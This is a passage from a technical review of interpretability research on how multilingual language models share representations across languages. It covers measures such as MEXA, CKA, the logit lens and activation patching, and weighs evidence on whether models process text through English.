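Researchers must also choose the languages in the dictionary's training data. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language, even for models whose training data was 90% English, and they consider this necessary for a fair comparison. A dictionary trained mostly on English would have many detailed features for English text and few for Arabic. An Arabic text might then activate only 100 features where its English translation activates 240, which would limit the overlap to 100/240, or 0.42, however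 similarly the model represents the two texts. Alternatively, Arabic text might activate features learned from English because the dictionary has no better ones, which would make the two languages look more alike than they are in the model.

Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of each language, but it still often split Arabic words into small fragments. Sixteen Arabic tokens therefore contain fewer words than sixteen English ones, so a feature for a particular concept has fewer chances to be active in the Arabic text. The entropy score would then understate how much the feature responds to Arabic.

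### Cosine similarity and finding the translation

Measures on whole hidden states avoid these problems, because they need no dictionary. They do need a single list of numbers for each sentence, although the model has a separate hidden state at every token. Each token's hidden state can include information only about that token and earlier ones, so a plain average gives a lot of weight to tokens with little context. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, use an average in which later tokens count for more. In a sentence of T tokens, token t has the weight

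w_t = t / (1 + 2 + … + T)

so the four tokens of "The cat drinks milk" have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Another option is to use only the last token. Either way, word order matters, because a language that puts the verb last will give it more weight than English does.

The simplest way to compare two such lists, x and y, is their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x · y / (|x| |y|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high value can mean very little, because the hidden states of language models tend to point in broadly similar directions whatever the text is about, which researchers call anisotropy. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If the model appends 5 to both, they become (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5), and their similarity rises to 25/26, or about 0.96, even though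 they are no more alike in the values that distinguish one sentence from another.

Kargaran and colleagues compared English with 116 other languages in two older models, Gemma 1 7B and Llama 1 7B. Languages whose sentences had high cosine similarity to their English translations also tended to have high similarity to English sentences that were not translations, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.91. So raw cosine similarity mostly indicates how close a language's hidden states are to the English ones in general.

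Their own measure, MEXA, asks instead whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to any other sentence. For n pairs of sentences, let c_ij be the cosine similarity between sentence i in one language and sentence j in the other. Then

MEXA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ c_ii > every c_ij and c_ji with j ≠ i ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The following table has similarities for three sentences, with the true translations on the diagonal.

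| | French 1 | French 2 | French 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| English 2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| English 3 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The first pair passes because 0.90 is the highest value in both its row and its column. The second fails because English 2 is closer to French 3 than to its own translation. The third passes, so the score is 2/3. Another language with values of about 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere would have a much lower average cosine similarity but a MEXA score of 1.

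High MEXA scores are very unlikely to occur by chance. In a table of random numbers, a diagonal value has a 1/(2n − 1) chance of being the highest of the 2n − 1 values in its row and column. With 100 sentences this is about 0.5%, and according to Kargaran and colleagues the probability of a score of 0.05 or more is 0.00016. MEXA also predicted performance better than raw cosine similarity did. Across languages, its correlation with accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, was 0.93 for Gemma 1 and 0.84 for Llama 1, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for cosine similarity.

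The score still depends on the sentences. If all 100 were about different topics, a model that represented only the topic could find every translation. Sentences that differ in a single detail would be a much harder test. MEXA also counts a near miss as a complete failure, and it can't distinguish between two languages that both score 1. It normally compares each language only with English, so it doesn't directly measure how close French is to Chinese.

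The method researchers use to combine scores from all layers can change which model ranks higher. On the FLORES collection of translated sentences, Gemma 2 9B had an average MEXA score of 0.51 across layers, and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.41. When each model was scored by its best layer instead, Llama had 0.77 and Gemma had 0.72. The average depends on how many layers have well-aligned hidden states, while the maximum depends only on the best-aligned layer.

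A higher MEXA score doesn't necessarily mean more cross-lingual transfer. In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on English and one other language, using tokenizers that gave different shares of their vocabulary to each language. Better tokens made translations easier to match in the early and middle layers. In the English–German models, the score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with a tokenizer built for 419 languages and at layer 10 with one built for just these two. Yet the tokenizer made almost no difference to how much training on one language helped with the other. Each tokenizer's average effect was within half a percentage point of the overall mean.

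### Centred kernel alignment

Cosine similarity and MEXA compare an English hidden state directly with a French one. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the relationships among English sentences with the relationships among their French translations. If the hidden states for English sentences about cats and dogs are close together and far from the one for a sentence about tax, CKA is higher when the French hidden states follow the same pattern. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for comparing neural networks.

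The calculation starts with a table X of English hidden states, one row per sentence, and a table Y of French ones in the same order. Researchers first centre both tables by subtracting the average hidden state. This also removes any constant that the model adds to every sentence, like the 5 in the earlier example. They then calculate the inner product of every pair of English sentences, which gives a new table K = XXᵀ, and do the same in French to get L = YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables:

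CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the sentences are arranged in the same way in both languages. A small example with three sentences, whose representations are already centred, shows what the score leaves out.

| Sentence | English hidden state | French hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−2, −2) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |

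The French states are the English ones turned by 90 degrees and doubled in length. Every inner product in L is four times the corresponding one in K, so CKA is exactly 1. But each French state has a cosine similarity of 0 with its English counterpart. The sentences are arranged the same way in both languages, but along different directions. Since features are directions, the two languages may have no features in common.

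Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to give the same result after a network's representations are rotated, because separately trained networks can represent the same information along different directions. But a single model applies the same weights to every language, so if English and French use different directions for the same information, later layers will not automatically process them in the same way.

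This problem occurs in practice. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) measured CKA between models that had each learned only one language. The models had separate parameters, vocabularies and training texts. Averaged over 36 language pairs, CKA in the last layer was 0.78 for translated sentences, compared with 0.17 after the researchers shuffled the sentences of one language. The models scored highly even though they can't share features in the sense that matters here, because they are separate models.

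The similarity that CKA picks up is real and can be useful. Zhou and colleagues used parallel sentences to find a rotation from the English model to the German one. When they put rotated English hidden states into the German model on questions about capitals, its answer usually changed to the English model's answer. But they had to supply the rotation, so high CKA between two languages in one model is good evidence that the model organises their content in similar ways but poor evidence that it uses the same features for both.

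The CKA value also depends on how researchers combine tokens. With a plain average over each sentence, Zhou and colleagues got 0.72 for translations and 0.15 for shuffled sentences. When they compared matching words instead, the values fell to 0.38 and 0.03. The 0.38 for words may be as impressive as the 0.72 for sentences, since both are far above their baselines.

Shuffling is important because CKA can be well above zero for unrelated data. In the toy example, swapping the French versions of sentences 2 and 3 lowers CKA only to 0.7. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level increases with a model's width (the length of its hidden states). For random, independent hidden states of width d and a sample of n sentences, the chance level is roughly d/n as long as d is much smaller than n. With 10,000 sentences, this is about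 0.05 at a width of 500 and 0.1 at a width of 1,000. Larger models are usually wider, so they can have higher CKA scores even when the real similarity is no greater. The chance level of MEXA, by contrast, depends only on the number of sentences.

Depth causes a similar problem when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, because deeper models give them more chances to find a high score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 34-layer models have 1,156. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the sentences many times and recalculate the reported score each time, including the search for the best layers. Scores within the normal range for shuffled data become 0, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect match is still 1. When they applied this correction to earlier evidence that vision and language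 models become more alike as they grow, most of the trend in CKA and similar measures disappeared, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

CKA is also sensitive to a few unusual points. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) compared a set of hidden states with a copy in which 2% of the points were disturbed. CKA fell almost to zero as the disturbance grew, even though the other 98% were identical. A few badly translated or oddly formatted sentences could therefore make two languages look unrelated.

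### The logit lens

The logit lens, which *Getting More from Less* (2024) credits to the blogger nostalgebraist, doesn't compare two texts at all. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. Researchers take the step that normally produces the output scores and apply it to the hidden state h at layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(Wᵀ · LN(h_ℓ))

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result shows which output tokens the hidden state is closest to at that point. Von Rad and colleagues used it on "The capital of France is" and its translations. The early layers gave unrelated tokens such as "Human", and the correct answer appeared only later.

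To find out which language a middle layer is closest to, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave models multiple-choice questions in many languages. They calculated the probability of the answer choices in the language of the question and in English, adjusting for answers of several tokens, and took

log ratio = ln( p(answer in the question's language) / p(answer in English) )

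If "lait" has a probability of 0.02 and "milk" 0.08, the log ratio is ln 0.25, or −1.4, and the hidden state is closer to English. A value above zero means the hidden state is closer to the question's language. Lim and colleagues interpret positive values as a sign that the model is working in a space specific to that language instead of a shared one.

The measurement does not establish that conclusion. For one-token answers, the log ratio is the difference between the two tokens' scores, since the rest of the softmax cancels out. Suppose a hidden state contains a language-agnostic milk feature that adds 3 to the score for "milk" and 2 to the score for "lait". The log ratio is −1, which looks like English. If a French feature then adds 2 to the score for "lait", the log ratio becomes +1, which looks like French. The French feature changed the sign, while the milk feature stayed equally active.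 Adding a hundred other shared features that favoured neither word would not change the log ratio.

The ratio also doesn't show how much the hidden state resembles either word. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 give the same ratio as 0.00001 and 0.000001, although in the second case the hidden state resembles neither word. Middle layers may represent information in a form that only later layers turn into words, and the logit lens can miss it. Still, Lim and colleagues found that the answers they read from the higher layers, though noisy, were correct more often than chance, so the readings contain some information about what the model will answer. Some answers don't identify a language at all, since "Paris" is the same word in English, French and German.

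The logit lens can't show whether a model works in English or with concepts shared across its languages, because a shared concept could also give an English reading. This could happen if training on mostly English data left the concept's direction closer to the English word than to its translations.

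## Where in the model the languages meet, and whether the meeting place is English

A model completing "Le chat boit du" has to process French tokens at the input and produce a French token at the output. Its first and last layers are therefore tied to a particular language, while the layers in between are freer to work with concepts. Consistent with this, most studies find that languages overlap least near the input and output and most in the middle.

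Lindsey and colleagues saw the pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they measured feature overlap at each layer. Features at the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific, and those in the middle were more language-agnostic. The team connects this with detokenization in the early layers and with the model turning concepts back into tokens near the output.

### A controlled experiment with five languages

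Researchers can't change the training data of a finished commercial model to see what produces the pattern, so Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models. The main ones have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, follow the design of OpenAI's early GPT-2, and were trained on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, depending on the model, and the other four languages divided the rest equally. Each model was trained on about 3.55 billion tokens, so the 90% model saw about 3.2 billion tokens of English and only 89 million of Arabic.

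The team trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and calculated an entropy score for each layer, which is higher when features are active more evenly across languages. The score was low in the first layers, rose steeply towards the middle and fell again before the output. All four mixtures showed this pattern, so the middle layers remained multilingual even at a 36-to-1 ratio of English to Arabic.

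Another model was trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English except the odd phrase on foreign web pages. Its curve had the same shape, with the peak in layers 5 and 6. This is the study's most useful result on the role of English, because a model can hardly work entirely in a language it has not learned. The experiment shows that a model can form shared middle layers without a majority language, English or otherwise. Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared middle "a fundamental architectural property", which is too strong a conclusion from one small design.

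The pattern was missing in a set of four-layer models with about 69 million parameters, whose layers all had similar scores. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. Depth is a plausible reason, since four layers leave little room for separate stages. But these models were also trained on different data, simple stories in translation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of the training data.

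The curve is less certain at its ends than in the middle. Many features in the earliest layers respond mainly to a single token, so they look monolingual in the 100 sequences that activate them most. In a larger sample, they are also active on unrelated tokens, some in other languages, and the layer's score is higher. For Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model the team examined for comparison, the larger-sample score rises sharply in the last layer instead of falling. The team suspects this is a side effect of training the transcoder, because the features responsible are only weakly active.

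Sharing also depends on the word the model is about to write. For "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", which should continue with "seasons", the attribution graphs had multilingual groups of features in the middle layers. For "It was a piece" and "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), the next words are "of" and "de", and the features that contributed to them were mostly language-specific. The difference makes sense, because "seasons" has a close counterpart in each language, while the rules for prepositions vary between languages.

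Models also link words with the same meaning in different languages at different depths, depending on the word. The first layer sometimes already linked such words when the tokenizer left them whole.

### The features that belong to one language

After the middle layers have represented a concept, the model has to express it in a particular language, such as German or Arabic. Harrasse and colleagues trace this step to a small set of features in the last layers that are active very often, some of them on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language. The tokens where these features are inactive come mostly at the start of a text, where it may not yet be clear whether the language is English, French or German.

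In the graphs, these late features get their information about the language from early features and from the input tokens. This explains how a model can use shared features in its middle layers and still write in the right language.

The team tested the late features by switching off those of one language and adding those of another, with activity taken from a translated prompt. The word in the new language rose in the ranking of possible outputs, but it usually reached first place only after the team changed more features or tried several strengths. This suggests that the choice of language depends heavily on the late features, but probably not entirely.

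The number of language-specific features depends heavily on the definition. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found 540 among about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, or roughly one in 4,000. That is an average of 36 for each of the 15 languages they studied. They counted a feature as language-specific if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in one language, and less than half as often in every other language.

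These criteria exclude rare features, such as one for a single French idiom. The figure of 540 therefore covers common language markers, not everything in the model that serves only one language. Common features can also matter far out of proportion to their number, because they are active on so many tokens. The SAEs in this study keep at most 32 active features per token in each layer. If a layer had five French features, each active on half of all French tokens, they would make up on average 2.5 of the 32, or about 8%.

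Some of the labels fit poorly with the criteria for selecting features. Two Korean features have labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but to qualify they had to be active in nearly all the Korean texts, and few of those can have been about the king. The labels probably describe only the texts that activate these features most strongly.

Most of the 540 features were in the middle and late layers, and the trend was similar in Gemma 2. Features common to nine or more languages were instead concentrated in the early to middle layers, somewhat earlier than the other studies suggest. This may be because Andrylie and colleagues considered only very common features, which may include ones for punctuation.

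At each layer of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, Deng and colleagues ranked features by their average activity in one language minus their average activity in nine others. In most languages the top feature scored far above the next, and it was usually enough to identify the language. Removing a language's top two features at a layer made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on the others. The separation was incomplete, though, because in six layers of Gemma 2 2B the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

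The same study shows that these features respond to context as well as to tokens. When a French or Korean noun came at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature became more active on it and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. Both changes were larger in deeper layers. The features therefore mostly reflect the word's own language early in the model, but increasingly reflect the language of the surrounding text, which is more useful for predicting what comes next.

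Andrylie and colleagues changed all of a language's features in every layer at once. Weakening them mainly harmed the model's predictions in that language. Strengthening them could make the model write in that language, but high strengths often made the text incoherent. The information seems to be spread over many layers, and later layers can restore what an intervention removes, which may help explain why Qian and Scherrer's single-layer changes failed.

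### Why shared features do not bring equal performance

Although the languages share so much, the five-language models still performed better in English, even when it made up only 20% of the training data. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues compared successful and failed answers to *The opposite of "men" is "* and its translations.

The researchers found two competing mechanisms. One group of features connects men with women and promotes the correct answer, and another copies "men" from the prompt. In the 90% English model, the men-and-women group was missing from the Arabic graph, and the model gave the wrong answer. The group appeared in Arabic once the English share fell to 50%. When the researchers added the group to the Arabic run in the 90% model, the model gave the correct answer.

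In other failures, the group was present but weakly active. Strengthening it while weakening the copying group corrected these answers too. The team searched strengths from 1 to 30 in each direction for the ones that worked best. The corrections show that the features can produce the right answer, but they are weaker evidence that low activity in those features was the main cause of the failures.

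Harrasse and colleagues attribute much of the problem to tokenization. Their tokenizer used an average of 1.97 tokens for an Arabic word and 1.53 for an English one, and 89% of the Arabic pieces had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English pieces. For example, it splits the Arabic for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The first few layers then have to reassemble words, and the features that produce the answer receive a weaker signal. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connections from the input to these features tended to be (a correlation of −0.82). But with only five languages, something else that distinguishes Arabic could have produced much of this correlation.

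The late layers may be a second weak point. The team trained copies of a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared the transcoder features before and after. The features changed most in the last layers, where the altered features promoted more words in the chosen language. Harrasse and colleagues infer that the original model had difficulty turning shared concepts into words in these languages. But extra training on Arabic alone would probably strengthen Arabic output features even if the original model had no such difficulty, because the model no longer has to produce the other four languages.

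### English words in the middle layers

Shared representations in a model's middle layers could still be closer to one language than to the others. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the models translated French words into Chinese after seeing four examples. The prompts contained no English, but when a model translated "fleur" (flower) into "花", the researchers used the logit lens to decode its intermediate layers and got the English word "flower".

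In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle before declining, while the Chinese word's rose slowly and overtook it in the last few layers. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all behaved this way, both when translating and when filling in a missing word. When the models only had to repeat a Chinese word, its probability rose alongside that of the English word.

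To explain these results, Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, in directions partly separate from those that determine the output tokens, and that these concepts are closer to English words than to words in other languages. They prefer this to another possible explanation, that the model translates everything into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed a related idea, the semantic hub hypothesis. In their account, text in different languages and other inputs such as code and images pass through one shared space, which researchers can read most easily in the model's dominant language.

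In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim that models take their key decisions in a space centred on English. They studied whole sentences instead of single words. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". It showed no English counterpart for small grammatical words such as "du".

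They then had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in the hidden states. The Mandarin results are especially useful because a match can't come from a word spelled the same in both languages, as "water" is in English and Dutch.

| Model | Languages in training, as listed in the study | Mandarin words whose English equivalent appeared |
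|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

The share falls as the number of training languages rises, which suggests that the lean towards English comes at least partly from the data. But the four models differ in many other ways, and only Aya lists Mandarin among its languages. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models go through English more often, but Aya has half the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B and a lower share.

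Their other main evidence comes from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the hidden state to change what a model writes. A vector for love, for example, could be the hidden state for "love" minus the one for "hate". Schut and colleagues made vectors for 72 words from sentences in five languages, then tested whether adding each vector would make the model use its word in a sentence in a chosen language. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the output language. The team argues that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

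That does not follow if the model represents some languages more clearly than others. Suppose there is one shared direction for "animal", and English sentences activate it with a strength of 1 but Dutch sentences with only 0.6, because the model has seen less Dutch. A vector made from Dutch sentences would then contain less of the concept and steer less well, although both languages use the same direction. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages, particularly in the early middle layers, but that part of the difference between them depended on the language.

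Their experiment with capital cities gives some support to a shared representation. They took the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch, and supposed that each was the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language. A mixture of the two would then be

α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English) = h(Ottawa) + α · h(Dutch language) + (1 − α) · h(English language)

The Ottawa part is the same for every value of α between 0 and 1, so the model should still answer correctly as the balance of languages changes. As this account predicts, accuracy on such mixtures generally stayed between the accuracies for the two languages alone. The models also tended to answer in English.

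### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues propose that these findings could be reconciled if Claude 3.5 Haiku uses multilingual features, especially in the middle layers, but has English as its default output. Their evidence comes from the connections in the graphs for the opposite of "small".

The multilingual features for saying "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages. In English, they therefore affect the output more directly and depend less on word-specific features like those in the French circuit.

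The model selects English indirectly. Features that detect an English quotation mark have a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features, but they suppress other features that would have suppressed English, an arrangement known as double inhibition. For example, the strongest negative connection of one English quotation-mark feature goes to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in other languages, above all English.

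An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A shared feature for largeness adds 3 to the score for "large" and 1 to the score for "grand". A Romance-language feature adds 3 to "grand" and subtracts 2 from "large". In a French text both features are active, and "grand" scores higher, 4 to 1. In an English text the quotation mark suppresses the Romance feature, so "large" scores higher, 3 to 1, although no feature specifically promotes English.

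This account would also explain the English words that Wendler and Schut found, since the logit lens decodes the middle layers, before the late features for French or Chinese have affected the output.

Lindsey and colleagues inferred the double inhibition from connections in one model and did not test it with a separate intervention. But results from other models fit the idea of a default language. Harrasse and colleagues found that dominant languages had fewer high-frequency features than others, and that the late English group was sometimes missing in the 90% English model. Andrylie and colleagues report that English was an exception in their steering experiments, where its features may have had little effect on the model's predictions. They suspect that the SAEs split English into finer features that their criteria missed, which is possible because English dominated the training data of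 both the model and the SAEs. The result would also fit English being a default language, which would need fewer features of its own.

Another result that seems to support a special role for English is less convincing. Harrasse and colleagues report that 77 to 84% of the features specific to other languages overlap with English-specific ones, with the higher figure in models that saw more English. But they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each, which can't be true of most features. The percentages don't fit the definition, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

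### Changing a Chinese answer through English words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, returns to the opposite of "small" in Chinese with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a new tool. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for the layers still to come:

p_ℓ = softmax(Wᵀ · LN(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The table J_ℓ describes how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ affects the last layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. The method uses it to list the words that the hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the hidden state. Without J_ℓ, the method is the ordinary logit lens.

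On the Chinese prompt, the middle layers showed "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, "大". The researchers then swapped the strengths of the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The model's answer changed from "大" to "长", the Chinese for "long". Unlike the logit lens studies, this experiment shows that the directions with English labels influence the Chinese answer.

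The paper concludes that the model in some sense "thinks in English" here. The result of the swap is equally compatible with a shared concept whose default output is English. A direction is labeled "big" because it tends to make the model say "big" in an average text. A language-agnostic direction for largeness could do that too, if its strongest connection was to the English word. A more informative experiment would make the same swap with the directions for "大" and "长" in the same layers. If this had little effect on the Chinese answer, the case for English would be stronger.

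The word "Chinese" also appeared in the middle layers, and the paper suggests that it represents the language into which the model must translate. Another experiment in the same paper gives reason for caution. The researchers showed the model passages in languages such as Spanish, each accompanied by a question. On the question's tokens, they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage.

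The name of the language was about equally visible in all these tasks, but it affected the answer only when the model had to report the language or reason about it. So the presence of "Chinese" in the antonym prompt doesn't show that it determines the answer's language. The model may get the answer's language from features like the late ones in Harrasse and colleagues' models, or directly from the text, since the swap covered only the question and left the Spanish passage unchanged.

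### Which findings conflict

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to work "in English". Lindsey and colleagues test whether different languages activate the same features, while logit lens studies measure which words the hidden states are closest to. A model can use the same features across languages and still have hidden states that are closest to English words. Wendler and colleagues describe concepts that lean towards English, and Lindsey and colleagues describe shared features with an English default, so their accounts are very similar despite being based on different measurements.

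The measurements by Schut and colleagues also fit these accounts. Even their finding that grammatical words rarely go through English agrees with the language-specific circuits for prepositions in the small models. Only their interpretation conflicts, because they reject a language-agnostic space in favour of an English-centred one. Their evidence shows that English has an advantage in these models, but not that the models translate French or Chinese sentences into English before processing them.

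The model without English shows that languages can share features in the middle layers without English as an intermediary. It can't show whether a model trained mostly on English uses English that way. A model trained on 90% French data would be more informative. If models simply lean toward the majority language in their training data, this model's middle layers should be closest to French words, and its default output should be French. The lean may also depend on model size, as larger models may stay closer to the language of the prompt.

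The findings on the early layers are harder to reconcile by interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues find little sharing there, while Andrylie and colleagues find many of the most widely shared features in the early to middle layers. The studies used different models, different kinds of dictionary and different criteria for sharing. Measuring the overlap of translated and unrelated texts in Llama 3.2 1B, with the same SAEs, would show whether those early features respond to what a text means or only to things most texts share, such as punctuation.

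## Tests that shared features for grammar and word meaning affect the output

A feature can be active in many languages without having the same effect in each. Suppose a model has a feature for plural subjects that is equally active on "the dogs" and "les chiens". Later layers might use it to choose the English verb form but use a separate feature that responds to "les" to choose the French one. An overlap score would count the plural feature as fully shared, but switching it off would change only the English verb.

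If strengthening a plural feature makes the verb plural in both English and French, later layers must respond to the feature in both languages. This test also helps distinguish a plural feature from one that is merely correlated with plurals. For example, plural subjects often occur with number words, so a feature for number words could look like a plural feature in several languages, but strengthening it would probably not change the verb.

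The feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku tested whether shared features affect the output, but mostly for one pair of adjectives, "small" and "large". Experiments on open models cover more words, more languages and several parts of grammar.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other. If the output changes, the copied part contained something the model can use, and the new output suggests what it was. The method works on whole hidden states, so it doesn't depend on the quality of an SAE.

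Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to word translation in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each prompt gives five example translations and then a word to translate. One prompt, the source, might ask for the Italian word for the German "Buch" (book). The other, the target, might ask for the Chinese word for the French "citron" (lemon). The experiment has four steps:

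1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state at the last token after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the target prompt up to the same layer.
3. Replace the hidden state at the last token with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and record the probabilities of "book" and "lemon" in Italian and Chinese.

The researchers did this for 200 pairs of prompts, one layer at a time. The usual answer depended on the layer.

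| Layer | Usual answer in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | Lemon, in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | limone | Lemon, in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | libro | Book, in Italian |

In the first 12 layers, the copied state makes no difference. The last token is only a quotation mark, and its state does not yet contain information about what to translate or into which language.

The middle row is the most informative, because "limone" is not the right answer to either prompt. By layer 12, the copied state contains the instruction to write Italian, but not yet the word to translate. Later layers get that word from its position in the target prompt, which still has "citron". The model can therefore combine a language from one prompt with a concept from the other.

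This order, language first and concept second, may be particular to translation. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work by Fierro and colleagues on factual questions found the opposite order. The middle stage was also less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where information about the language and the concept may arrive at nearly the same time.

To produce the remaining combination, "book" in Chinese, the researchers changed the hidden states at the word to be translated, instead of at the last token. They replaced the states at "citron" with those from "Buch", in the chosen layer and every later one. The model then usually answered "书", the Chinese for "book", as long as the replacement began by layer 15. Starting after that was too late, because information about "citron" had already reached the last token.

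### Averaging a concept over several languages

A model could pass all these tests without a shared concept of a book. It might have a German "book" and a French "book", with a separate translation circuit for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, as Schut and colleagues supposed for the capital of Canada, the average over five languages is

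concept(book) + average of the five language parts

If the five languages share one representation of a book, averaging across them keeps the concept at full strength. If each language has its own representation, the average is a mixture of five, each at a fifth of its normal strength, which should make translation harder.

The researchers averaged the hidden states for the same concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then substituted the average for the hidden states of the French word. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose above its level with a single source prompt. Five other models also improved, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

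Averaging may help partly because it reduces ambiguity. The Spanish "muñeca" means both "doll" and "wrist", but the German and Russian words for "doll" don't mean "wrist". Averaging across these languages would keep the "doll" meaning strong and weaken the "wrist" meaning. A control experiment supports this kind of explanation. Averaging prompts from different languages raised the probability, but averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples did not.

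The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Chinese was one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from the word that the model had to produce. Separate circuits for each language could also produce this increase if their effects added up, with each of the five contributing a fifth of the usual effect on the model's output of "书". That seems unlikely in a network with many thresholds, where a signal at a fifth of its strength may have no effect, but the average alone can't rule it out.

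A second experiment avoids the problem with Chinese. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a list of English words with definitions and replaced the last word's hidden states with an average of hidden states from other languages. The model then wrote an English definition of the concept. These definitions were about as similar to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when it saw the English word itself, or slightly more similar. This is good evidence that the averaged state contains a usable concept, because the model can't write a definition by copying a single word.

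The concepts came from a list of 200 things that are easy to draw. Words for such things have close translations in most languages, which makes them a favourable case for finding shared features. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test concepts like "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Features for number, gender and tense

Grammar is a harder case than nouns because languages differ in which grammatical distinctions they mark. For example, every French noun has a gender, while Turkish has no grammatical gender. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammatical features in 23 languages. They used Llama 3 8B, whose training data was over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for those 23 languages.

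The researchers first trained simple classifiers to detect a grammatical property, such as the past tense, from the hidden states in the middle layer. Each classifier dealt with one property in one language. The next step was to find out which SAE features each classifier depended on. Activation patching would need a separate run for every feature, and there were about 33,000 of them, so the team used a faster approximation called attribution patching:

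estimated effect = (new activity − old activity) × slope

The slope is how much the classifier's score changes relative to a small change in the feature's activity. If a feature goes from 4 to 0 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is −2. The slope can change along the way, so the team combined slopes from ten points between the two values.

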